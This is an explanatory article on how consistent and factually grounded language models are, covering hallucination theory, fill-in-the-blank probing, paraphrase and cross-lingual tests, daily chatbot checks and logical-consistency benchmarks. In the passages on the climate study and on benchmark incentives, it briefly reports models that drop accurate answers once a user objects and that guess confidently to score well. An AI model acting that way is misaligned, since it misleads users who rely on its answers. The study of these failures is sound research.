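# Consistency and factual grounding of what large language models know

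## Fluent, correct, consistent, grounded: four different properties

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People use them as reference works, asking for dates, names, drug doses and court cases. The answers come in clear, confident prose whether or not they are right, and a model that states a fact correctly in one reply may contradict it in the next. Researchers who study this behaviour want to know what it means to say that a model knows something.

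Judging what a language model knows requires distinguishing four properties that usually occur together in a well-informed person's answers. An answer is fluent if it reads like competent prose, correct if it is true, consistent if it agrees with the model's other answers, and grounded if it depends on a stored fact or a source rather than only on plausible wording.

### From context to next word

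A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. How it processes them depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The larger version of BERT, a Google model from 2018, has 340 million weights, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has more than 600 billion. The weights normally stay fixed after training, and whatever facts they hold make up the model's parametric memory. The output also depends on the context, the text the model is currently processing, which includes the user's question, the conversation so far, any document a search tool has fetched, and the words the model has already produced.

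For each token in the context the network computes a list of numbers, then revises that list layer by layer, drawing on the lists of other tokens. These lists are the hidden states. Language models differ mainly in how they compute them. The last step is much the same everywhere, and Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, write it like this:

p(next token | context) = softmax(**Wh** + **b**)

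Here **h** is the final hidden state at the end of the text, **W** is a learned table with one row per vocabulary token, and **b** is a list of learned offsets. The sum gives every token a score. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the example that the British rock band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. The gig was in Manchester in 1991. Suppose the context ends with "Oasis played their first gig at the" and only three continuations have scores high enough to matter. In this example, the invented scores are 3 for Boardwalk, 2 for Haçienda (another Manchester club of the time) and 1 for Cavern. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

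The program then picks a token. It can always take the most likely one, or it can sample, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. With sampling, the model in this example names the Haçienda about one time in four. The program adds the chosen token to the context and repeats the whole calculation for the next one. If it chose "Haçienda", the following words will fit a gig there, so the model may add details to the error, such as a date and a support act. No step in this loop compares the sentence with anything outside the context and the weights.

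### Why likely text can be false

Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the network's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the actual next token throughout a huge collection of text. Almost every sentence in the collection is grammatical, so the network learns grammar thoroughly. It learns facts only where the text makes them predictable. Thousands of pages mention the capital of France, but a private person's birthday may appear on one page or none.

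In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Every reply was in the right format, and none was worded as a guess.

The usual name for this is hallucination: a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that it follows from the statistics of pretraining, even if the training text contains no errors at all. They start with a base model, one fresh from pretraining, and turn it into a judge. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible but wrong ones. The judge accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and rejects it otherwise. The test for the judge is a mixture, half of it true statements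 from the training distribution and half of it errors picked at random. The theorem links the two rates:

share of errors in the model's own output ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

For birthdays the second term is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The third, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration (a mismatch between a model's confidence and how often it is right), and "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that it stays small after pretraining. The remaining term is the judge's error rate. The spelling of a name doesn't reveal a birthday, so the judge can only guess about people the training text never mentions, and the model's own statements about them must often be wrong. The share of facts that the text mentions exactly once can be used to estimate how often. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should hallucinate on at least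 20% of birthday facts.

The theorem's bound applies to base models that fit their training distribution well, not to every possible program. A program that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that recites an error-free training text, but both are useless as models of language. Commercial assistants also go through post-training, a second stage in which developers try, among other things, to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors that remain to incentives. Most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank or an admission of ignorance, so a model tuned to score well will guess. This part of their argument depends on how benchmarks are scored, so a change in scoring could weaken it.

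### Accuracy, consistency and grounding

Accuracy is the share of answers that match the facts. Because sampling makes answers vary, one reply is a poor measure of accuracy. Calderon and colleagues therefore put each question to a model eight times at temperature 1, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. They scored each question by dividing the number of correct replies by the total number of correct and incorrect replies, leaving out those that were only partly right or could not be checked.

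Consistency has no such settled measure. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found that authors either use their own narrow definitions, which sometimes contradict each other, or give none. A workable definition is agreement among a model's answers to questions whose answers ought to agree, whether or not those answers are true. The simplest way to measure it, which is close to what many of the surveyed studies do, is to calculate the share of all pairs of answers that match.

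If a model is asked five times when Oasis first played in public and wrongly answers August 1993 each time, all ten pairs of answers agree, so its consistency is perfect but its accuracy is zero. DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays also score zero for accuracy, but no two of them match. The consistent error is arguably worse for a user, because asking again exposes inconsistent guesses but seems to confirm a consistent one. The false date could even come from a source, such as a misprint on one fan site that a dozen others copied.

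A second model names the right club three times in five, so its accuracy is 0.6. If its two wrong answers name the same club, four of the ten pairs of answers agree, and if they name different clubs, only three do. The same accuracy can therefore go with different degrees of consistency. Someone who asked the question once would see only a right or wrong answer and could not measure either property. Calderon and colleagues count a question as answered when its grade exceeds 0.5, so they would count this one as answered. The rule is reasonable for sorting thousands of facts, but a user who asks this model once still gets a wrong answer in two cases out of five.

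In a third case, the model is perfectly accurate and consistent about where Oasis made their debut, but only because the prompt mentions that it was at the Boardwalk. Without that sentence, its answers vary. The correct answers are grounded in the context and reveal nothing about parametric memory. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) describes experiments in which relevant passages significantly raised BERT's scores on a test of factual recall. Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose. A lawyer who pastes in a contract wants answers that come from the contract, while a researcher who wants to know what the weights contain has to keep the answer out of the prompt.

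This last case also suggests how to test for grounding. Grounding concerns what an answer depends on, so the tester has to change something, for instance by removing or altering the source, and see whether the answer changes. Testing accuracy instead requires an answer key, and testing consistency requires comparing several answers.

Some theories of hallucination define it by grounding alone, regardless of truth. In Kalai's earlier framework with Santosh Vempala, as *Innovation* (2026) explains, a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training documents could produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. A true statement missing from Wikipedia therefore counts as a hallucination, while an error copied from an article does not. Readers of a reported hallucination rate need to know whether it counts ungrounded statements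 or false ones.

### One fact, asked five ways

Asking the Oasis question in several forms can show all of these properties. The direct and reverse questions below follow Calderon and colleagues, and the other three rows extend their example.

| Form | Prompt | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Where did Oasis play their first gig? | The Boardwalk |
| Reverse | Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club in Manchester? | Oasis |
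| Negated | Complete the sentence: "Oasis did not play their first gig at ..." | Any venue except the Boardwalk |
| True or false | "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk." True or false? | True |
| Beside a contrary document | A passage which states that Oasis first played at King Tut's in Glasgow, then the direct question | The Boardwalk, or King Tut's if the user wants to know what the passage states |

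Reversing a question can require adding details. A band has only one first gig, but a club may host the first gigs of many bands, so the reverse question needs the word "famous" and the name of the city. Sheffield also had a club called the Boardwalk, where the Clash played their first gig when it was still the Black Swan. If the question didn't name the city, "the Clash" would be a defensible answer. Calderon and colleagues had the same problem when they built their test. Several films may have premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so their reverse question about one of them also names its director. They discarded 31.5% of the candidate facts because the direct and reverse questions didn't form a valid and non-trivial pair.

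Each of the other rows can also mislead. Almost any venue makes the negated sentence true, so that test is informative only when the model fails it by answering "the Boardwalk". A model that answers "true" to everything passes the fourth row, so a fair test also includes a false version, such as the same sentence with the Haçienda as the venue. In the fifth row, an answer can be faithful to the document and still be false.

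### Knowledge bases and parrots

In 2019, Petroni and colleagues asked whether a language model could serve as a knowledge base, a database that stores facts as triples such as (Dante, born in, Florence). They rewrote facts as sentences with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ...", and counted a model as knowing a fact if it filled the blank correctly. BERT suited this method because it is trained to fill in blanks. On some 34,000 facts from the T-REx collection, BERT-large's first guess was right 32.3% of the time, averaged over 41 kinds of relation. For comparison, conventional software built a database from sentences that stated those facts, and with generous help in matching names, this database scored 33.8%.

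"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" warned that BERT might not succeed "for the right reasons" and could have learned merely which names tend to occur together. One of the paper's baselines ignores the subject of the question and always returns the most common answer for the relation, such as the same language for every film. It scored 22.0% overall. On relations where many subjects pair with many objects, BERT-large barely beat it, at 24.3% against 22.0%. On one-to-one relations such as "capital of", the baseline scored 1.8% and BERT-large 74.5%. Correct answers there depend on the particular country or city, so the weights must have held something about individual places. But that group contains only two relations and 937 facts, and the average across all relations hides the contrast.

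Petroni and colleagues regarded their scores as a lower bound, because a model that fails with one wording might succeed with another. This assumes that the model has stored the fact and that a bad wording merely fails to retrieve it. Kassner and Schütze (2019) challenged this assumption in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* by adding the word "not". BERT-large completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", and gave the word a slightly higher probability after "cannot". If the first completion shows that BERT knows birds can fly, the second should show that it knows they can't. On T-REx relations where many subjects share an object, BERT-large's first guess was the same with and without the negation 45% of the time. For one version of ELMo, an older kind of network, the figure was 89%.

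A single added word could also turn a right answer into a wrong one. BERT-large completed "Talk? Birds can" with "talk". On 7,034 T-REx facts that it had answered correctly, putting a well-chosen wrong word before the prompt lowered its precision by 59.9 percentage points. Kassner and Schütze concluded that the models' behavior was closer to shallow pattern matching than to recalling facts.

Another of their experiments complicates that conclusion. They trained a BERT model from scratch on an artificial language with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. The model memorised both kinds but extended the pattern to new sentences with an accuracy of only 0.2. After further training to label sentences true or false, it labelled unseen sentences perfectly. So the network could learn the distinction, but it had not learned it from filling in blanks. All these models date from 2019 or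 earlier and had no training as assistants, so the figures don't indicate how a 2026 system handles "not".

The linguist Emily Bender, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and two co-authors gave the sceptical view its best-known name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They argue that a language model strings together linguistic forms from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". One would expect such a system to produce fluent falsehoods and to contradict itself, for example by saying both that a bird cannot fly and that it flies.

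The journalist Kelsey Piper has objected that the description fits pretraining but overlooks the later stage in which developers train models to follow instructions and prefer accurate answers. A different objection comes from experiments on a small network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the predicted moves changed to match. So a network trained only to predict can represent what its data describe, and the fact that a model was trained to predict text doesn't imply that it contains only text patterns. Othello has simple rules and a board of 64 squares, though, so these experiments don't settle whether anything similar holds for a subject like the early history of Oasis.

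All this left open whether a model's answers draw on one shared body of knowledge. If a single stored fact produces the answers in every row of the table above, they should all be right or all be wrong, and changing that fact in the weights should change each of them. If there is no shared fact, each answer depends on how much similar text the training data held, and a model may easily get from Oasis to the Boardwalk but never from the Boardwalk to Oasis. A third possibility is that the fact is stored once but only some questions can retrieve it. A wrong answer to the reverse question fits the second and third possibilities equally well, so counting right and wrong answers to single questions could not show which possibility is correct.

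## The same question asked again, reworded or translated

Asking a question several times gives more evidence than asking it once, but only if the tester controls what changes between attempts. Answers to an identical prompt can differ because the program draws tokens at random. Rewording the prompt gives the network different tokens, which changes the probabilities it computes, so even its most likely answer can change. Translation replaces nearly every token, and the training text may contain far less about the subject in the new language.

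### Counting pairs of answers

The share of matching pairs, known as pairwise consistency, can be calculated without listing every pair. A set of *n* answers forms *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and an answer that occurs *k* times supplies *k*(*k* − 1)/2 matching ones. With the sum taken over the distinct answers, this gives:

pairwise consistency = Σ *k*(*k* − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1)

If a model answers five phrasings of a question with A, A, A, B and C, the formula gives 30%, even though 60% of the answers are A. The 30% is the chance that two people who pick different phrasings at random get the same answer.

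Some studies use a stricter measure, the share of questions for which every answer is identical. If nine out of ten replies to a true-or-false question are "true", 36 of the 45 pairs match, so pairwise consistency is 80%, but the question doesn't count as consistent under the stricter measure. Even a five-five split scores 44% on pairwise consistency. A consistency figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

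Measuring consistency also requires deciding when two answers match. According to Novikova and colleagues, early studies compared tokens, while later ones compare meanings, so "the Boardwalk" and "a Manchester club called the Boardwalk" can count as the same answer.

### Rewording: the ParaRel test

Much of the later work on rewording builds on ParaRel, a test that Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They started with the fill-in-the-blank sentences of Petroni and colleagues and added paraphrases, taking some from an existing collection and some from Wikipedia, and writing others themselves. ParaRel has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a product's maker. Graduate students who checked a sample of sentence pairs judged them to be paraphrases 95.5% of the time.

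Elazar and colleagues measured consistency only on the 31 relations that have a single right answer. Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria, so two different answers about its neighbours needn't conflict. The models had to choose from a list of possible answers for each relation, which makes the task easier than free completion. They took each model's top-ranked choice rather than sampling, so every disagreement came from the wording.

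| Model | Accuracy on the original pattern | Pairwise consistency | Right on every pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% |
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7% | 52.1% | 23.8% |

BERT-large correctly predicted Amsterdam as the birthplace of the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw when the sentence used "was born in", but it predicted Madagascar with "is native to" and Luxembourg with "is a ...-born person". "Native to" often describes plants and animals, which may be why Madagascar came up. The model wrongly attributed Yahoo! Messenger to Microsoft under all three patterns the paper lists.

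Consistency varied by relation, from 92% for capital cities to 44% for owners. It was higher for facts that BERT-large got right under at least one pattern (65.2%) than for facts it never got right (48.1%), so knowledge and consistency tend to go together. But even when the model never found the right answer, nearly half of its pairs of wrong answers matched.

More training data did not always make models more consistent. Elazar and colleagues compared small RoBERTa models trained on growing amounts of text. Accuracy rose at every step, but consistency was 37.1% after one million tokens, about 30% after ten million and 100 million, and 50.6% after a billion. The model trained on the least text also had fewer weights, which may explain why it was more consistent than the next two. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) used models from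 the same series, trained them further on a reasoning task, and found that accuracy and consistency both rose steadily.

Developers can also train for consistency directly. Elazar and colleagues gave BERT-base extra training that penalised differences between its probabilities for paraphrases. They trained on three relations and tested on 25 others, where consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0% and accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%. Without the ordinary word-prediction part of the extra training, consistency reached 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%, below the score for always giving the most common answer.

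All these models are small and old by the standards of 2026. Newer ones may be less sensitive to wording, since Calderon and colleagues found that rewording the questions in WikiProfile, their test of factual recall, had no significant effect.

### Translation

*Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (Fierro and Søgaard, 2022) extended the ParaRel method to other languages. According to the summary in *Evaluating Knowledge-based Cross-lingual Inconsistency in Large Language Models* (2024), the multilingual models mBERT and XLM-R were about as inconsistent in English as the English-only BERT, and more inconsistent in 45 other languages. Inconsistency here means giving different answers to paraphrases in the same language. Cross-lingual consistency, which is agreement between languages, needs a separate measure because a model can be similarly accurate in two languages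 while getting different facts right in each.

Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, proposed one called RankC. The tester gives the model the same question in two languages with the same *M* candidate answers, and ranks the candidates by the probability the model assigns them in each language. P@*j* is the share of the top *j* candidates that the two rankings have in common. RankC averages these shares with weights that fall off exponentially:

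RankC = Σ *w*ⱼ × P@*j*, where *w*ⱼ = e^(*M* − *j*) / Σₖ e^(*M* − *k*)

With three candidates, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose the English ranking for the Oasis question is Boardwalk, Haçienda, Cavern. If the Polish ranking swaps the top two, the first places don't match, but the top-two and top-three lists overlap completely, and RankC is 0.33. If it swaps the bottom two, RankC is 0.88. The score doesn't depend on which club is correct. It can't reach zero, because the full lists always contain the same candidates.

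Qi and colleagues found low average consistency between languages. Larger models were more accurate in most languages but not visibly more consistent. Agreement was higher between related languages, but it tracked shared vocabulary more closely than kinship. Qi and colleagues suggest that facts may spread between languages mainly through shared words, and less through a deeper representation that is independent of language. The evidence is correlational, and languages that share vocabulary often share much else, such as an alphabet and a history of translation. *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (2025) makes a tighter comparison by keeping the sentence in one language and switching only the name of its subject into another.

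Researchers at University College London and UNESCO have since tested 33 newer models, including leading commercial ones, on climate science. The Russian technology site iXBT described the results in *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* ("AI loses up to 35% of its accuracy if the user argues about climate", 2026). When the team tested 12 languages besides English, average accuracy fell by only a few percentage points for some models and by 10–16% for others. The same model answered nearly half the questions differently depending on the language.

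The last figure is compatible with the fall in accuracy, though it sounds worse. If a model gives one answer in 12 languages and another in the thirteenth, its answers differ by language, even though they match in 66 of the 78 language pairs, or 85%. iXBT's account doesn't explain how the researchers counted, or whether they repeated questions within a language. Without repeats, some of the difference could come from sampling.

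### Ten identical prompts

The simplest test is to repeat the same prompt. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) collected 719 hypotheses from 127 open-access articles in marketing and management journals. They asked ChatGPT ten times whether each hypothesis was true or false and compared the replies with the published findings. They used GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025.

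| Result | GPT-3.5, 2024 | GPT-5 mini, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.5% | 80% |
| Consistency, as reported | 80.2% | 86.8% |
| Right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |

In both years the consistency figure equals the sum of the last two rows, so it is evidently the share of hypotheses that received ten identical answers. The 72.9% is the share that received ten correct answers. The paper's abstract makes the two easy to confuse by calling consistency poor because over a quarter of the hypotheses had at least one wrong answer. That group is 27.1% of the total, but GPT-5 mini got about half of it wrong every time, which is perfectly consistent. Its answers varied on only 13.2% of all hypotheses, down from 19.8% for GPT-3.5.

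Much of the agreement may come from the model's tendency to answer "true". On hypotheses that the research had not supported, accuracy was 13.6% in 2024 and 16.4% in 2025. Since overall accuracy still reached 80%, unsupported hypotheses can have made up at most about a quarter of the set. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have scored about 75% or more, with perfect consistency. Cicek and colleagues also give an accuracy of 60% after correcting for chance, but that correction assumes that a guesser is right half the time, which is too low for such an uneven set and so favors the model.

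Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes the tools as free and commonly available, and OpenAI offered stronger models in both years. The results may fairly represent what non-paying users got, but they don't show how the best models of 2025 or late 2026 would have done. They also don't show what caused the improvement, because the two models differ in much more than age. Cicek and colleagues acknowledge that a published result doesn't guarantee that a hypothesis is true, and that other systems need formal testing.

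They also don't report whether each repeat began a new conversation. If the ten prompts shared one, the earlier answers could have influenced the later ones. The climate study tested the effect of objecting to an answer before asking again. The replies of all 15 models tested for this became much less accurate over several rounds of argument, and the remark "I don't think that's right" was usually enough to change an answer.

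### The same questions every day

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers simple facts and contested civic topics such as voter ID. Staff scored the replies by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. They counted a chatbot as consistent if it gave "materially the same answer" over time and when asked in different ways. Many answers were reliable, but Full Fact describes clear failures of consistency in "a handful of cases", including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer.

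The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, in *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, various models answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. On 4 August Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had arrived by small boat in the first half of the year. The correct information was available, but Gemini had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from a running total of 14,526 that also included 1 August.

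Daily testing is close to what users experience, but it mixes several causes of inconsistency. An answer can change overnight because of sampling, a model update or a web search that finds a different page. Sometimes the right answer changes too. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July, so a chatbot that switched names on the right day would have been correct throughout, even though its answer changed. DeepSeek still named Starmer on 15 September. *Jagged competencies* keeps the right answer fixed by giving ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral the same prompts about the same data over fifteen weeks, and still reports significant differences in consistency between them.

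### Missing fact, unstable route or random draw

A changing answer can mean that the model never stored the fact, that it stored the fact but only some prompts retrieve it, or that sampling sometimes picks an unlikely token. The ParaRel results suggest that the first two are both common. For BERT-large, at least one pattern produced the right answer for 65.7% of the facts, but every pattern did so for only 29.5%. Elazar and colleagues took the facts that no pattern retrieved as evidence that the model had not stored much of the collection. The facts that only some patterns retrieved, about 36% of the total, look like knowledge that the model stored but could not retrieve reliably. Some of these must be lucky guesses, though, because the model was tested with eight or nine patterns and chose from a short list of candidates.

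To separate the explanations, a tester has to vary the wording and repeat each wording many times. The tester fixes the model version, turns web search off, starts a new conversation for each attempt and, as a control, asks the same questions about a band that doesn't exist. The control shows how often the model names the Boardwalk just by guessing. The invented results below show how many times out of ten the model names the Boardwalk.

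| Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Invented band, highest count | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 7 | 1 | Stored fact, random sampling |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Stored fact, unstable route |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Missing fact |

Turning sampling off is a useful extra check but can't replace the repeats. If the program always takes the most likely token, the model in the top row will probably be right under every wording. The model in the bottom row will also give a stable answer, but that answer will be a guess. With sampling on, guesses tend to vary, so disagreement among samples can warn of an error. Turning sampling off removes that warning. Even the bottom row doesn't prove that the fact is missing, because an untried wording might retrieve it.

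A model that always answers a question correctly in English and never in Polish may have one stored fact that the Polish prompt fails to reach, or it may have stored the fact only in a form tied to English words. More paraphrases won't distinguish these, so a better test is to insert a new fact through English and ask for it in Polish. When Qi and colleagues did this kind of experiment, new facts were more likely to spread to languages in which the model's answers already agreed well with its answers in the language of the edit, so how readily a fact carries over seems to depend on the pair of languages.

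## Answers that cannot all be true

A model can contradict itself across different questions, as well as across rewordings and translations of the same question. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Macaw, a question-answering model from 2021. Macaw answered yes to "Is a sparrow a bird?" and "Does a bird have feet?" but no to "Does a sparrow have feet?" Counting matching answers can't detect this conflict, so the tester needs rules for which combinations of answers are possible.

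A set of answers is logically consistent if all of them could be true together. Checking the answers two at a time can miss an inconsistency. Macaw's three answers cannot all be true, but any two of them can, since a sparrow could lack feet if some birds had none, or if it weren't a bird.

| Relation | Rule | Answers that conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false | Yes to "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" and yes to "Oasis did not play their first gig at the Boardwalk" |
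| Entailment | If the first statement is true, so is the second | Yes to "Oasis have played at the Boardwalk in Manchester" and no to "Oasis have played in Manchester" |
| Contrapositive | "If A, then B" means the same as "if not B, then not A" | Yes to "If a band is from Manchester, it is from England" and no to "If a band is not from England, it is not from Manchester" |
| Transitivity | If A comes before B and B before C, then A comes before C | The first gig came before the first album, the album came before the 1996 Knebworth concerts, but the gig did not come before the concerts |

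Tests that allow the answer "unknown" need a further rule. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) requires that if a statement is unknown, its negation is unknown too. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) treats "unknown" as making no claim, so it can't conflict with any other answer. A model that answers "unknown" to a statement and "true" to its negation breaks the first rule but not the second. A model that always answers "unknown" is consistent under both. The reversal curse, a model's failure to recall a fact in the reverse direction, needn't involve a contradiction either, because a model can fail to recall a fact without making a claim that conflicts with it.

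### Contradictions that errors alone produce

Suppose a model judges a statement and its negation, gets each right 90% of the time, and makes its errors independently. The two answers are compatible if both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The model therefore contradicts itself on 18% of the pairs, even if its only fault is an ordinary error rate. In general, a model with accuracy *p* answers consistently on a fraction *p*² + (1 − *p*)² of the pairs.

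At 90% accuracy, agreement can range from 80% to 100%, depending on how far the errors overlap. If the model works out both answers from one stored fact, it will get both right or both wrong, and agreement will be close to 100%. Agreement above the 82% expected from independent errors therefore suggests that the answers draw on shared information, which may be false. Uneven difficulty can also raise agreement a little. If the model never misses the easier half of the pairs and gets 80% right on the rest, independent errors produce 84% agreement.

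Agreement below the baseline means that the errors tend to fall on different questions. A habit of answering yes has this effect, because answering yes to both a statement and its negation always gives one right answer and one wrong one. At 90% accuracy, this habit can lower agreement by at most two points. At 60% accuracy, it can lower agreement from the baseline of 52% to as little as 20%.

Contradictions are less likely when one statement entails another, because only a yes to the first and a no to the second conflict. With the same 90% accuracy, this happens 9% of the time if both statements are true, but only 1% of the time if the first is false and the second is true. The same model can therefore have very different contradiction rates on tests with different mixtures of questions.

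### Recent tests against the baseline

*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* introduced ConsistencyBench in 2026, with 1,904 questions in 493 linked sets. It covers eighteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best result came from an older model, GPT-4.1, which answered 83.0% of individual questions correctly but was consistent on only 46.7% of the sets.

The abstract doesn't define "set-level consistency." If it means that every answer in a set is right, GPT-4.1's score is roughly what its error rate predicts. The average set has 3.86 questions, and a model that is right 83% of the time, with independent errors, would answer every question correctly in about 49% of sets that size. If the term means only that the answers don't conflict, independent errors would produce a higher score, and GPT-4.1 did much worse than they would explain.

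Some of the other results are harder to explain by chance. The gap between accuracy and consistency was as large as 57 points. If errors were independent and equally likely on every question, the gap could be at most about 46 points. In models with gaps above that limit, the errors must have been spread across many sets rather than concentrated in a few. One hard question in most sets would be enough to cause this.

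*Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* examines cases where a model accepts all of an argument's premises in separate queries. In these cases, seven models denied the conclusion between 17% and 58% of the time, depending on the argument's length and structure. These figures also need to be compared with the error rate on the conclusions, because the two would be equal if accepting the premises had no influence on the final answer.

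*LogiConBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast exceed 95% accuracy on older tests, and offers a harder task. The model receives two to five statements and has to list every combination of true and false that avoids a contradiction. GPT-5 gave exactly the right list 34% of the time on average, and most of the other 13 models did so less than 1% of the time. But a single error makes the whole list wrong. Five statements have 32 combinations, so a model that judged each one correctly 97% of the time would produce a perfect list only 38% of the time. When asked to judge a single combination, the strongest models scored between 85% and 95%.

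### Dates, maps and family trees

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, tested transitivity by asking twelve models to compare every pair of items in a list. For one list of 20 dated items, the models had to say which item in each pair came first. The researchers drew each answer as an arrow from the earlier item to the later one. If the arrows form a loop, the answers can't all be true.

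The inconsistency score is the number of arrows that point backwards when the items are put in an order that fits the answers well, divided by the number of pairs. A model that answered "before" to every question, whichever item came first, would score 100%. Finding the best order can take too much computation, so the score is an upper limit on the inconsistency.

| Model | Ancient dates | Recent dates | US states, east–west | Family tree (errors) |
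|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.5% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 9.8% |
| o4-mini | 14.7% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57.1% | 63.0% | 79.5% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.9% | 27.0% | 88.2% | 68.6% |

A program that looked up each date in a fixed list would never produce a loop, even if every date in the list was wrong. The loops therefore show that a model's answers don't all come from one such list, or that it makes mistakes when comparing the dates. Models clearly had trouble with comparisons on the maps. American longitudes are negative when measured eastwards, and many models made mistakes with pairs such as −82 and −91, so a model could know where both places are and still put them in the wrong order.

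The last column differs from the others because it counts all wrong answers, whether or not they contradict each other. Lin and colleagues gave the models ten relationships among 11 people and asked for the rest. Most errors involved in-laws or a person's sex. DeepSeek-R1 called the same person a great-grandfather in one answer and a grandmother in another.

### Choosing the most probable compatible answers

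If a model's answers conflict, a separate program can search for the most probable set of consistent answers. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) did this with Macaw's yes-or-no answers about 85 animals and plants. The researchers supplied 2,612 rules, such as that dogs have tails and that nothing is both a dog and a bird. Each answer had a weight based on Macaw's confidence, and each rule had a weight too. A constraint solver, which searches for truth values that meet as many weighted conditions as possible, then changed some of the answers.

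One of Macaw's errors was to call a pine both a plant and a vertebrate. Suppose it gives "a pine is a plant" a probability of 0.7, "a pine is a vertebrate" 0.8 and "a pine is a tree" 0.9 (these numbers are invented). The rules are that nothing is both a plant and a vertebrate, and that every tree is a plant. Multiplying the probabilities gives each combination a score:

| Plant | Vertebrate | Tree | Score | Obeys the rules |
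|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.504 | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.126 | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | 0.024 | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | 0.014 | Yes |
| No | No | No | 0.006 | Yes |

The three combinations missing from the table break a rule. The best permitted answer is that a pine is a plant and a tree but not a vertebrate, so the solver changes only the second answer. Without the statement about trees, it would have kept "vertebrate" and rejected "plant", since 0.3 × 0.8 is more than 0.7 × 0.2. BeliefBank adds up penalties instead of multiplying probabilities, and it lets the solver break a rule in exchange for a penalty, but the principle is the same.

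After the repairs, Macaw's answers satisfied about 95% of the rules that applied to them. Its F1 score, which combines the share of true statements it accepted with the share of accepted statements that were true, rose from 69.3% to 85.8%. Before the repairs, Macaw accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it agreed that a poodle is a bathroom. The rules suited this weakness because rules about what a thing can't be are good at catching false statements that a model has accepted.

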